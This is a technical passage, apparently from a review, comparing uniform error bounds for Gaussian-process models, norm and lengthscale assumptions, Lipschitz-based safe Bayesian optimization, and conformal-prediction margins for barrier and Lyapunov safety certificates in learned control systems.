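The length of the noise vector does not depend on x, so a bound on it holds at every state. The disadvantage is the factor of about √N. If all N measurements are at x itself, the weights are about 1/N each, and the noise sum is the average of the noise, whose typical size is σₙ/√N. But the noise vector is about σₙ√N long and the weight vector about 1/√N, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, which is the product of these lengths, is about σₙ however many measurements there are. The bound does not shrink with N because it also covers noise that lines up perfectly with the weights.

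Abbasi-Yadkori (2013), in the thesis *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, also uses Cauchy–Schwarz, but measures the noise vector differently, giving little weight to patterns of noise that the kernel would not mistake for a function. This gives

η(x) = σ(x)·[B + √(ln det(I + K/σₙ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))]

For N measurements at one state, the determinant is only 1 + N/σₙ², so the factor grows far more slowly than √N. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) gives the bound in this form. Teutsch and colleagues print it with twice the log-determinant, which makes the tube wider than necessary. The bound is loose far from all data because σ(x) multiplies the noise factor too. There, σ(x) is large but the weights are almost zero, so hardly any noise gets into the prediction.

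Teutsch and colleagues avoid Cauchy–Schwarz for the noise and use a grid instead. Their derivation has four steps.

1. Bound the exploration error. In the RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel centred at x, so the bracket is at most B times the norm of k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ(x)k(·, xᵢ). Working out this norm gives σ̃(x), where σ̃² = σ² − σₙ²‖w‖². The exploration error is therefore at most Bσ̃(x), slightly less than the Bσ(x) of the other two bounds.
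2. Bound the noise at one state. There the weights are fixed numbers. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the sum exceeds cσₙ‖w(x)‖ with a probability of at most 2exp(−c²/2).
3. Require this at all Z points of a grid. The failure probabilities add up to at most 2Z·exp(−c²/2), so c only has to grow like √(2 ln Z).
4. Extend the bound between grid points. The kernel is Lipschitz continuous, so the weights change little over a short distance, which adds a small grid term Δ.

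The result is

η(x) = Bσ̃(x) + σₙ‖w(x)‖·√(2 ln(4π_N Z/δ)) + Δ

where π_N = π²N²/6 divides δ among all possible numbers of samples. N appears only inside the logarithm, apart from Δ, which a finer grid can keep small. The next table compares the factors that multiply σₙ‖w(x)‖ for δ = 0.001 on an interval of length 4, with a grid point within 10⁻¹² of every state. Both bounds are adjusted to hold for every N at once.

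| Samples N | Fiedler and colleagues | Teutsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 14.7 | 9.6 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 | 10.1 |
| 100,000 | 322 | 11.0 |

With the kernel of the example system and σₙ = 0.1, the grid term stays below 0.0002 in all four rows. (This includes a correction. The proof of Teutsch and colleagues takes 1 as the upper limit for the singular values of (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹, but the limit is 1/σₙ². For σₙ below 1, the printed grid term is therefore too small, which a finer grid repairs at almost no cost.)

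Only steps 2 and 4 depend on the type of noise, so Teutsch and colleagues can also treat correlated noise and noise with heavier tails. If the designer knows only the noise's variance, the factor grows with √Z instead of √(ln Z). For the grid in the table this would be more than a million, so the grid has to be much coarser and the tube becomes far wider.

When a controller learns while it runs, noise in early measurements influences which states the system visits later. The weights then depend on the noise, so step 2 no longer applies as it stands. Teutsch and colleagues treat the sampled states as fixed in advance, but Abbasi-Yadkori's bound allows states chosen in response to earlier measurements. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument of Fiedler and colleagues also works for such states, because the length of the noise vector does not depend on where the samples are taken.

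### Noise with a hard limit

If no noise value can exceed a known limit n̄, a bound can do without probability altogether. Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use one from Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2022). Its logic is that of a budget. The true function has a squared norm of at most B², and it misses each measurement by at most n̄, so

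‖f‖² + Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/n̄² ≤ B² + N

With n̄ in place of σₙ, the prediction μ makes the left-hand side as small as possible, and the minimum is yᵀ(K + n̄²I)⁻¹y. Any function that differs from μ at x exceeds the minimum by at least the squared difference divided by σ²(x). Therefore

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² + N − yᵀ(K + n̄²I)⁻¹y)

This bound holds at every state, however the samples are chosen. The measured values affect the width here, because data that are harder to explain reduce the number under the root. If that number is negative, either B or n̄ is too low, but a positive number does not prove that they are right.

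The drawback is the N under the square root. Because the bound assumes only a limit on the noise, it has to allow for noise that pushes every measurement the same way, so repeated measurements help much less than they do with random noise. The proof also requires that the noise never exceed this limit. Gutierrez and Hoagg describe the noise as normally distributed with standard deviation n̄ and also as never larger than n̄. These descriptions conflict, because about a third of normally distributed values are more than one standard deviation from the mean.

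### The tube as a margin

The half-width η(x) takes the place of the constant r in the robust conditions. In the example system, where μ(x) estimates the unknown wave f(x), the requirement on the input becomes

u ≥ 1 − 0.45x − μ(x) + η(x)

With a constant r, feasibility was guaranteed at every safe state only if r was below about 0.22, because the condition is tightest near x = 0.46. With a tube, only the states near that point need such accuracy, and at x = 1.5 a half-width of 0.89 is still acceptable.

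By a rough calculation with σₙ = 0.1, the factors in the table and a moderate B, the uniform guarantee requires about 20 measurements at x = 0.46 to bring η there down to 0.22. With a bound of two standard deviations, one measurement is enough.

In continuous time, each component of the dynamics has its own tube with half-width ηᵢ(x), so the uncertainty set at each state is a box. The margin in the barrier condition is then the sum of ηᵢ(x)|∂h/∂xᵢ| over i, which is the form Gutierrez and Hoagg use. If the unknown part includes the control gain, σ depends on the input and the filter must solve a cone program.

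For Lyapunov functions the condition is that η(x) stays below the tolerated error. Lederer and colleagues apply this to a system that has to follow a moving target:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = f(x) + u

Their controller subtracts the prediction μ(x) and adds linear feedback. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in position and velocity, and let q = λe₁ + e₂ for a chosen λ > 0. Then

q̇ = f(x) − μ(x) − κq

where κ is the feedback gain. With V = q²/2, V decreases wherever κ|q| > η(x). If η̄ is the largest half-width along the way, |q| therefore settles to at most η̄/κ, and since ė₁ = −λe₁ + q, the position error settles to at most η̄/(κλ). (The printed theorem limits the whole tracking error to η̄/(κ√(λ² + 1)). This is slightly too small, because a constant model error of η̄ would hold the position error at exactly η̄/(κλ).) More data near the desired path or a higher gain makes the position error smaller.

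### Updating the tube while the system runs

A controller that measures continuously can narrow the tube during operation, but the matrix K grows with every sample. Gutierrez and Hoagg keep the number of samples fixed, at 100 in their simulations, and replace one every millisecond. Half of the samples cover the current neighbourhood and half preserve the model elsewhere. Their method adds each new measurement to the local group, moves the local sample with the least weight in the current prediction to the other group, and then drops that group's most redundant sample, the one with the largest sum of kernel values. Updating the old matrix inverse takes on the order of N² operations, while computing a new one takes on the order of N³.

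Each exchange would otherwise make μ and η jump, so the controller blends from the old values to the new ones. Gutierrez and Hoagg use the same weights for both, for instance 30% old and 70% new. If f lies within the old and new tubes, it also lies within the blended one, by the triangle inequality, so the guarantee holds during the transition. Dropping samples is also safe, because the bound with a hard noise limit is valid for any data set. But it widens the tube where those samples were taken, so the margin is larger if the system returns there.

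In one simulation, a pendulum had to stay within 45 degrees of upright while following a path that came close to this limit. Before any data were collected, the half-width of the tube was about 1,005 rad/s². When the filter used this initial tube throughout, the pendulum stayed safe but left the desired path near the limits. When the filter used the updated tube and the tracking controller used the updated prediction, the pendulum followed the whole path, and the filter eventually stopped intervening. When only the filter received the updates, the pendulum stayed safe but tracked poorly, so the tracking controller also benefits from better predictions. In a second simulation, of a wheeled robot among obstacles, the initial tube kept the filter active all the time. The filter places no limits on the input, so these tests do not show whether real motors could deliver the inputs that a wide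 tube requires.

### Large data sets

An exact Gaussian process becomes slow with thousands of samples. Dropping samples makes it faster but loses information. The alternative is to keep them all and approximate the kernel. Many fast approximations exist, but Jagdt and colleagues found none with a uniform error bound. Some have error bounds only at individual states. Others split the data among local models, which makes a single overall guarantee hard to derive, or bound the error in the kernel but not in the prediction.

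Their own method replaces the kernel with a sum of m sine and cosine terms whose frequencies lie on a regular grid, so fitting the model becomes linear regression with m coefficients. With N samples, adding another takes on the order of m² operations instead of N², and a prediction takes on the order of m instead of N.

A fixed rule sets the frequencies, so the possible effect of the omitted terms can be calculated. Let ε be the largest possible difference between f and the part of it that the m terms can represent. For the squared-exponential case, ε is at most 2B times the square root of the total weight of the omitted frequencies, and this weight falls extremely fast as the cutoff rises. The new bound has the same form as Abbasi-Yadkori's, but adds ε and, inside the brackets, a term of at most √N·ε/σₙ for the effect of the omitted part on the fit. In the pendulum simulation, ε was a hundredth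 of σₙ, so with 400 samples the term in the brackets is at most 0.2, compared with a B of 20, and the approximation barely widens the tube.

The theorem assumes that f has norm B with respect to the new kernel, which is periodic. Jagdt and colleagues make the period 20% longer than the region of interest, so that the repetition has little effect inside it. They need a separate tube for each state variable, and the failure probabilities add up. With δ = 0.05 and two state variables, the system is guaranteed to stay safe for all time with at least 90% probability.

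The number of frequencies below a given cutoff grows exponentially with the number of inputs to f. The pendulum has only three inputs (two state variables and the torque), so the simulation does not show how well the method would work for a robot arm with a dozen or more.

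## Whether the confidence tube contains the true system

The proofs for these tubes rely on assumptions that the designer has to supply: a kernel with a suitable lengthscale, a description of the noise and, if f is a fixed function, a bound B on its RKHS norm. If any of these assumptions is false, the tube may still contain f, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

### Why data cannot supply the norm bound

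Suppose that the measurements contain no noise, so yᵢ = f(xᵢ). Among all functions that fit them, the one with the smallest norm is a weighted sum of kernels centred at the sampled states. Call it f₁, and let g = f − f₁ be the rest of f, which is zero at every sample. In the RKHS, the inner product of g with the kernel centred at xᵢ equals g(xᵢ) = 0, so g is orthogonal to f₁. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

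‖f‖² = ‖f₁‖² + ‖g‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y + ‖g‖²

The data determine the first term but don't limit the second, so they give only a lower bound on the norm, while B must be an upper bound. Without noise, f₁ is also the Gaussian-process prediction, so the prediction error at x is g(x), which depends on the part of the norm that the data leave unknown.

Prior knowledge is not much help either. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the known formulas for the norm in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Some formulas need exact function values, and finitely many values give only a lower bound. Others describe the norm as an energy that gives more weight to high frequencies, which helps intuition but does not give a number. Knowing a Lipschitz constant is not enough, because a function with a single kink can have a small Lipschitz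 constant and still have an infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel.

### A check on the example system

The lower bound can at least show that a stated B is too small. For their safe-control experiment on the example system, Teutsch and colleagues print the squared-exponential kernel with ℓ = √2/20 ≈ 0.071, and B = 1. The unknown wave f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x) is about ±0.976 at x = ±π/20. These two states are more than four lengthscales apart, so the kernel value between them is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and K is practically the identity matrix. Hence

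‖f‖² ≥ 0.976² + 0.976² ≈ 1.90

and the norm is at least 1.38. Including the ten other states in the test range where sin(10x) = ±1 raises the lower bound to 2.00. Because f has a formula, its norm can also be computed exactly, from its Fourier transform, and it is 2.38. The paper does not include this calculation, but it follows from the printed kernel and function.

The premise B = 1 is therefore false, but the tube could still contain f. Before the first measurement, for example, the prediction is 0 and the tube is ±1, which contains f because |f| never exceeds 0.98. The experiment measured the number of feasible test states and the control cost, but not whether the tube contained f.

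The choice of B does affect feasibility. With B = 1 and no data, the input must satisfy u ≥ 2 − 0.45x, which is possible at every safe state because the input limit is 2.05. With B = 2.38 and no data, the requirement becomes u ≥ 3.38 − 0.45x, and none of the test states is feasible. A valid B would therefore have given lower success rates, at least while data were scarce. Teutsch and colleagues used the same B for all the bounds they compared, so the ranking of those bounds would probably not change much.

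By the end of the experiment, the controller has 1,000 noisy measurements, which is plenty to run this check itself while allowing for the noise.

### What happens when the bound is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues studied this in SafeOpt, an algorithm that can tune a controller through trials on the real machine. Here x is the controller parameters, f(x) is the resulting performance, and a trial is unsafe if f(x) is below a threshold. SafeOpt tries only parameters that it can infer are safe from a confidence tube and a Lipschitz constant. Fiedler and colleagues write that every implementation they know of replaced the tube's proven width with a rule of thumb, often two, three or four standard deviations.

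They first tested how often a tube of two standard deviations fails. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. On average, the tube missed part of the function in 27% of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, also with a norm of 10. Where they used a proven bound, they set δ to 1%.

| Basis for safety | Runs that could not start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance reached |
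|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proven bound, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proven bound, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Proven bound, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz constant and noise limit | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the permitted 1%, but the rate for one function was 13 times the permitted level. The average alone doesn't reveal this failure. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, which matters to a designer because their one machine could behave like the function with the high rate.

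Choosing a very large B to be safe can leave the algorithm with no new setting that is provably safe, so it cannot start. Doubling the correct value of B more than doubled the share of runs where this happened. It is also hard to tell how large B should be, because nobody can relate it to the machine. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of such algorithms in practice as long as it depends on a numerical bound on the norm. In controller tuning, an unsafe trial can mean running an unstable controller on the real machine.

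### Estimating the norm from random functions

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply that data can provide an upper bound if the designer accepts one more assumption. Their method generates 1,000 random functions, each a sum of at least 500 kernels, that fit the measurements to within the noise. The measurements determine some of the coefficients, and the method draws the rest at random between −1 and 1. It then discards some of the functions with the largest norms (nearly 80 at most, with the paper's settings) and uses the largest remaining norm as B. With more data, the functions differ less, so the estimate gets tighter.

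The proof assumes that the norm of f comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. It shows with 99% confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90%. If the tube itself has δ = 1%, it contains f with a probability of about 89%, which is low for a safety guarantee. The designer can ask for a higher probability, but then B is larger.

In a test with 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for two, well within the permitted 10%. These functions were themselves random sums of kernels, however, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is at least roughly true, not that the dynamics of a real machine resemble such sums. Tokmak and colleagues write that nobody has access to the distribution that f comes from, and that their assumption amounts to a prior on f. If f has a narrow feature that the random functions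 rarely have, the estimate can be too low, and the data may not reveal this.

Still, a prior that adapts to the data may be easier to justify than a fixed guess. The method also estimates separate norms for small regions around the data, which can be lower than the overall norm and so allow more exploration. On a real rotary pendulum, it improved two controller parameters in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

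### Relying on a Lipschitz constant for safety

The last row of the table above is Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. In this method, the Gaussian process only suggests which parameters to try next. Safety depends on a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the noise. A measurement y at x proves that x′ is safe if

y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ safety threshold

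The width of the tube now affects only how well the algorithm explores, so the designer can tune it freely. The method can therefore be both safe and fast using a tube of two standard deviations, which is too narrow for a guarantee but good for finding better parameters.

In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions by taking the steepest slope on a fine grid and adding 10%. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are also unknown in practice, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. This is true when only data are available, but an engineer can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation, and can judge whether a proposed value is plausible.

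A certificate can likewise use the Gaussian process as the learned model and take its margin from the Lipschitz curves around the data, but then noise no longer averages out. In the example system, f has a Lipschitz constant of 10, and the controller needs an estimate of f accurate to within about 0.22 near x = 0.46. If the noise can be as large as 0.1, a single measurement gives this accuracy only at states within 0.012 of the measured state.

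### The kernel and its lengthscale

The norm depends on the lengthscale as well as on the function. For f in the example system, the Fourier calculation gives:

| Lengthscale ℓ | Norm of f |
|---|---|
| 0.035 | 3.2 |
| 0.071 (used in the experiment) | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| √2 or more | infinite |

No lengthscale ℓ brings the norm below 2, so B = 1 is always too low for this kernel. The table also shows that too short a lengthscale does less harm than one that is too long. For a function of one variable, halving the lengthscale raises the norm by a factor of at most √2 and widens the tube between samples, so it mainly reduces performance. If the lengthscale is too long, every B that a designer would consider may be too low.

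Designers usually fit the lengthscale by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to the measured data. When data are sparse, this can produce a lengthscale that is far too long. Suppose the controller in the example has measured f only at the 13 multiples of π/10 in the test range, where f is zero. The likelihood is then higher for a long lengthscale, because a flat function fits the measurements well. With ℓ = 1 and σₙ = 0.1, the standard deviation midway between the central samples is about 0.07. The true function reaches ±0.98 there, about 14 standard deviations from the prediction, which is near zero. With ℓ = 0.071, the standard deviation at the same states is close to 1.

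More data would reveal the mistake here, but fitting can still be unreliable. Scampicchio and colleagues point out that the likelihood can have several local maxima, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, propose using a range of lengthscales instead of a single fitted value. They treat f as a random function and start with a prior distribution over its lengthscale. The data turn this into a posterior distribution, from which they take a range ℓ′ to ℓ″ that contains the lengthscale with 95% probability. The tube then uses the standard deviation for the shortest lengthscale, ℓ′. For a function of one variable, their theorem multiplies this standard deviation by

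√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (√β + 2‖y‖/σₙ)

where √β is the largest factor that any single lengthscale in the range would need if it were known to be correct. The other term allows for the change in the prediction from one lengthscale to another. It can be enormous: for 100 measurements of size 1 and σₙ = 0.1, it is 200. Capone and colleagues therefore leave out the proven factor in their experiments and use √2 standard deviations for all methods. The results show the benefit of the shorter lengthscale, but the theorem does not cover them.

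On the Sarcos data set, which comes from a robot arm and has 21 inputs, they trained the models on 5,000 samples. With the fitted lengthscales, 98% of the test outputs fell outside the tube, compared with 2% for their tube. With 50 samples of Boston house prices, the rates were 41% and 19%. Some of these misses are probably due to measurement noise, which the test outputs include but the standard deviation in their formula does not. In a simulation of a one-joint arm with ten training samples, the controller based on their tube reached the desired tracking accuracy, while the one based on fitted lengthscales did not.

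The remedy still relies on the prior and the chosen family of kernels, and Capone and colleagues note that it has no direct counterpart for a fixed function with a norm bound. A further test by Fiedler and colleagues shows that the problem remains in that setting. They ran SafeOpt with a proven bound but a lengthscale four times too long, using Matérn kernels, which suit rougher functions. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs and in 9.43% of runs for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but both are far above the permitted 1%. Performance hardly changed when the kernel family was wrong but the lengthscale was right, so Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the lengthscale matters more.

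### The noise

The noise assumption is easier to check with data than the other premises. Repeated measurements at one state show how much the noise varies and whether successive errors are related. Teutsch and colleagues note that their bounds stay valid if the designer uses upper limits for the noise parameters, so overestimating the noise does not invalidate the guarantee.

A constant bias is harder to detect. A sensor that reads 0.05 too high produces the same data as an accurate sensor measuring the function f + 0.05, so more data narrow the tube around the wrong function. For n measurements at one state with σₙ = 0.1, the uniform bound of Teutsch and colleagues has a half-width of roughly 1/√n. After about 400 measurements, the half-width is smaller than the bias, and from then on the tube misses f(x) more often than not. A tube with a half-width of two standard deviations reaches that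 point after 16 measurements.

Lahr and colleagues warn that the shrinking tubes can be misleading for this reason, and that it can be hard to ensure that noise is unbiased and independent in real experiments. Independence is especially hard to ensure for learned dynamics, because controllers often calculate velocities from successive position measurements, so two consecutive velocities share the error of one position measurement.

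Teutsch and colleagues give a version of their bound for correlated errors, which requires an upper bound C on the noise covariance matrix. It replaces σₙ‖w‖ with √(w · Cw). When all measurements share one random offset, this term correctly stops shrinking as data accumulate. But the bound multiplies the term by about 10, so an offset with a standard deviation of 0.05 keeps the half-width at about 0.5 or more, which is too wide for parts of the safe set in the example. A designer who knows that the offset never exceeds 0.05 can get a tighter bound by adding 0.05 times |Σwᵢ| to the ordinary one, where |Σwᵢ| is close to 1 near the data.

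Lahr and colleagues drop the assumptions about probability. They require only that the sum of the squared noise values stays below a known limit, so the noise may be biased or correlated. For each state, they calculate the highest and lowest values of f consistent with the data, this limit and B. No method can prove a narrower range from the same information. In a comparison with noise of at most 0.01, their tube was much narrower than Abbasi-Yadkori's when there were few samples. As the number of samples grew towards 1,000, their tube stopped narrowing, while Abbasi-Yadkori's kept shrinking because its bound relies on the noise being independent. Their tube still depends on the kernel and on B, and they leave the effect of errors in either to further research.

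## Residual bounds that are assumed, measured or calibrated

A confidence tube bounds the error at each state, but it requires a kernel, and often a norm bound, that are hard to justify. The basic robust condition needs only a single number r at least as large as the residual. A designer can get this number from physical knowledge, from the largest error on held-out data, or from conformal prediction, which uses held-out errors to compute a bound with a stated probability of covering the next error. These methods support quite different conclusions, even when they give the same number.

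### Physical knowledge

*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) includes among its test systems a 2,000 kg car whose resistance at a speed of v m/s is 0.5 + 5v + v² newtons. Suppose a model leaves out the resistance, and the designer knows only that it is at most 1,100 newtons at speeds up to 30 m/s. Dividing by the mass gives a residual bound of r = 0.55 m/s². This bound holds for every controller that keeps the car within that speed range, for any length of time and with no probability of failure.

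The disadvantage is that one worst case sets the margin everywhere. At 15 m/s the resistance is about 300 newtons, so the residual is only 0.15 m/s², but the controller allows for 0.55 m/s². Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) object in *Neural Barriers* that assumed bounds make controllers overly conservative in this way. The bound also fails if the car tows a trailer that the designer did not consider.

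Physics limits the true resistance but does not by itself limit the error of a network trained to predict it. The designer can bound that error by comparing the network's prediction with the physical limits. If the true deceleration lies between 0 and 0.55 and the network predicts 0.2, the error is at most 0.35.

### The largest error on held-out data

When physics gives no useful limit on the model's error, the designer can keep m samples out of training, measure the error at each, and take the largest. Errors on the training data would usually be too small, because the model was fitted to that data. Apart from measurement noise, the largest held-out error is a lower bound on the true maximum, since the error may be larger at a state that nobody sampled.

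It does limit how common larger errors are. Suppose that the samples are independent and that a new one comes from the same distribution. Each of the m + 1 errors is then equally likely to be the largest, so the new one exceeds all the others with probability 1/(m + 1). O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that this is exactly the expected share of exceptional points, and they also give the distribution of that share. The probability that it is larger than ε is

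(1 − ε)^m

With 1,000 samples, the expected share is about 0.1%, and there is a 95% chance that it is below 0.3%.

These figures do not show how large the exceptional errors are or where they occur. In the example system, a controller that knew f exactly would bring every safe test state to within 0.005 of zero in two steps and keep it there. The interval from 0 to 0.005 makes up 0.125% of the test range, so 1,000 uniform samples from that range have a 29% chance of all missing it. If they all missed it, a learned model could be badly wrong there without affecting the held-out maximum, even though the controller would spend almost all its time in that interval.

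Some designers extrapolate beyond the largest measured error. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) uses a second network to predict an error bound for each state and input. It then estimates the largest amount by which the error exceeds this bound and adds that amount to the bound. The estimate comes from the same extreme-value fit that some designers use for Lipschitz constants, so it can also miss a narrow spike. The paper nevertheless treats the resulting bound as valid throughout the domain at a chosen confidence level.

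### Conformal prediction on whole trajectories

A certificate needs the bound to hold at every moment of a run, so a small share of exceptional points is not enough. Hsu and Tsukamoto therefore treat each trajectory as one sample. They give it a score, the largest residual along the way:

s = max of ‖e(x(t), u(t))‖ over 0 ≤ t ≤ T

The designer records n calibration trajectories that played no part in training, sorts their scores, and chooses a permitted failure probability α. The margin r is the k-th smallest score, with

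k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 200 trajectories and α = 0.1, this is the 181st smallest score.

The justification is the same ranking argument as before. If the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. It is among the k lowest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Hence

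P(s ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α

This argument requires no kernel, Lipschitz constant or assumption about the shape of the error, and it works for any model and any number of state variables. The scores only need to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, so they do not have to be independent.

A trajectory counts as one sample however many measurements it contains. If k is larger than n, the method gives no finite bound, so a 90% guarantee requires at least nine trajectories and a 99.9% guarantee at least 999. When k = n, the bound is the held-out maximum.

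The probability is taken over both the calibration data and the new trajectory, so for a particular calibration set, the chance of covering the next trajectory can be higher or lower than the stated probability. With 200 calibration trajectories and α = 0.1, that chance has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across calibration sets. The guarantee also ends at time T, whereas a physical bound or a uniform confidence tube has no time limit.

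### Conformal robustness

Hsu and Tsukamoto use this r in the margin ‖∇h‖r for a barrier function h, or ‖∇V‖r for a Lyapunov function V, and call the result conformal robustness. With probability at least 1 − α, the true system then stays safe up to time T in the barrier case, or V decreases at the required rate up to time T in the Lyapunov case.

They tested the method on four simulated systems and learned each model by sparse regression, which selects a few terms from a list of candidate functions.

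| System | Certificate | Horizon T | Promised coverage | Margin r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Lyapunov | 5 s | 90% | 0.196 |
| Car following another | barrier | 5 s | 95% | 0.102 |
| Car steering round an obstacle | barrier, neural network | 10 s | 90% | 0.554 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Lyapunov, neural network | 5 s | 95% | 0.144 |

The controllers met the stability bound in both Lyapunov examples and stayed safe in both barrier examples only when they included the margin. The margin was large in the steering example, where r was more than half the car's speed of 1 m/s, but the car still reached its target.

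Under the stability theorem, as with the constant bounds described earlier, no continuous controller can satisfy the robust Lyapunov inequality all the way to the target. The pendulum test might not reveal this problem, because at the chosen decay rate of 0.5, V only has to fall to 8% of its initial value in five seconds.

The theorems also assume that the scores of new trajectories are exchangeable with the calibration scores, even though Hsu and Tsukamoto allow the inputs to differ between trajectories. They suggest weighted or adaptive conformal prediction for cases where this assumption fails, and leave the details to future work.

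### How the margin can invalidate itself

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the method itself tends to break this assumption. The margin r changes the controller, which changes the trajectories, and different trajectories have different residuals. The designer would have to run the final controller to calibrate r on the right distribution, but that controller depends on r.

Their counterexample uses the system with reversed control gain from the start of the report. The model is ẋ = u, the truth is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, and h(x) = x. The residual is therefore

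e(x, u) = −(2 + x)u

The initial states are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. During calibration, the controller always applies u = −0.3, for T = 2 seconds. The true state then obeys ẋ = 0.3(1 + x), which gives

x(t) = (1 + x(0))e^(0.3t) − 1

It moves away from the edge of the safe set, so every calibration run is safe. The residual grows with x and is largest at the end of the run, so the score is

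s = 0.3(1 + (1 + x(0))e^0.6)

This ranges from 0.85 for x(0) = 0 to 1.39 for x(0) = 1. With α = 0.1, the margin is the score for x(0) = 0.9:

r = 0.3(1 + 1.9e^0.6) ≈ 1.34

This is the exact 90% quantile, so the failure that follows has nothing to do with having too few samples.

Now the designer builds the robust filter with γ = 0.5, keeping u = −0.3 as the desired input. The robust condition is u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The desired input violates it at every state between 0 and 1, so the filter applies

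u = 1.34 − 0.5x

On the model this pushes the state away from the edge. On the true system it gives

ẋ = −(1 + x)(1.34 − 0.5x)

which is negative throughout the interval. Solving the equation shows that every run leaves the safe set within about 0.63 seconds. The residual at the start is at least 2.5, almost twice the margin that should cover it. The promised 90% safety has become 0%.

A larger margin does not help, because at x = 0 the filter applies u = r and the residual is then 2r. This system would have been safe with no margin. The filter would have applied the larger of −0.3 and −0.5x, which is never positive in the safe set, so the true state would never have moved towards the edge.

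The example is extreme, but it shows that a constant residual bound can fail for inputs outside the calibration data. Here the data contain only the input −0.3, while the filter applies inputs of 0.84 and above. A bound that grew with the input, such as (2 + x)|u|, would have prevented the failure because at the edge it would permit only u = 0, which leaves the true state where it is.

### Enlarging the margin before changing the controller

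To repair this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the controller in steps and allowing for the effect of each step in advance. In episode j, the controller uses the margin r_j. The designer runs it from randomly drawn initial states and takes a quantile q_j of the scores. This quantile is valid for the current controller, but for the next one the designer also needs to know how much the score can change.

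Suppose that changing the margin from r_j to r changes the score from any given initial state by at most κ|r − r_j|. If an initial state had a score of at most q_j under the old controller, its score under the new one is at most q_j + κ|r − r_j|. The new margin is therefore valid if

r ≥ q_j + κ|r − r_j|

The unknown r appears on both sides, but for κ < 1 the smallest solution has a closed form:

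- if q_j ≥ r_j, then r_{j+1} = (q_j − κr_j)/(1 − κ)
- if q_j < r_j, then r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ)

For example, suppose the current margin is 1 and the measured quantile is 1.2. With κ = 0.3, the new margin is 1.29, slightly above the quantile. With κ = 0.8, it is 2, because each unit of added margin may add up to 0.8 units of error that the margin must also cover. If κ is 1 or more, no increase is guaranteed to cover the resulting error. This is the case in the counterexample, where each unit of margin adds one unit of input and at least two units of residual, so κ is at least 2 and the method cannot certify a larger margin.

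The method uses a higher quantile than ordinary conformal prediction so that the guarantee applies to the particular calibration data collected. With 200 trajectories and α = 0.1, it uses the 196th smallest score instead of the 181st. With 90% confidence over the draw of calibration data, the next controller is safe up to time T from at least 90% of initial states, weighted by how likely they are. The first controller does not need to be safe, so failures in the first episode must be tolerable.

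The margins should eventually settle at a value r* that equals the 90% quantile of the scores it produces. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the distance to r* shrinks by a factor of

2κ/(1 − κ)

in each episode, apart from the error in estimating the quantile. This factor is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. A single update can therefore be valid for κ between 1/3 and 1, but the theorem does not show that repeated updates converge.

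### The constants behind κ

The method thus depends on κ, which is the product of two numbers. One is the largest change in the input per unit of margin, which the designer can study because the filter is known. The other, β, limits how much the score can change when the controller changes:

β = K_u + (K_x + K_u K_π) · L_u(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ, with Λ = L_x + L_u K_π

Here L_x and L_u are the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics with respect to state and input, K_x and K_u are those of the residual, and K_π is the controller's. The first term accounts for the immediate effect of a different input on the residual. The rest accounts for the two controllers' trajectories drifting apart, exponentially fast in the worst case.

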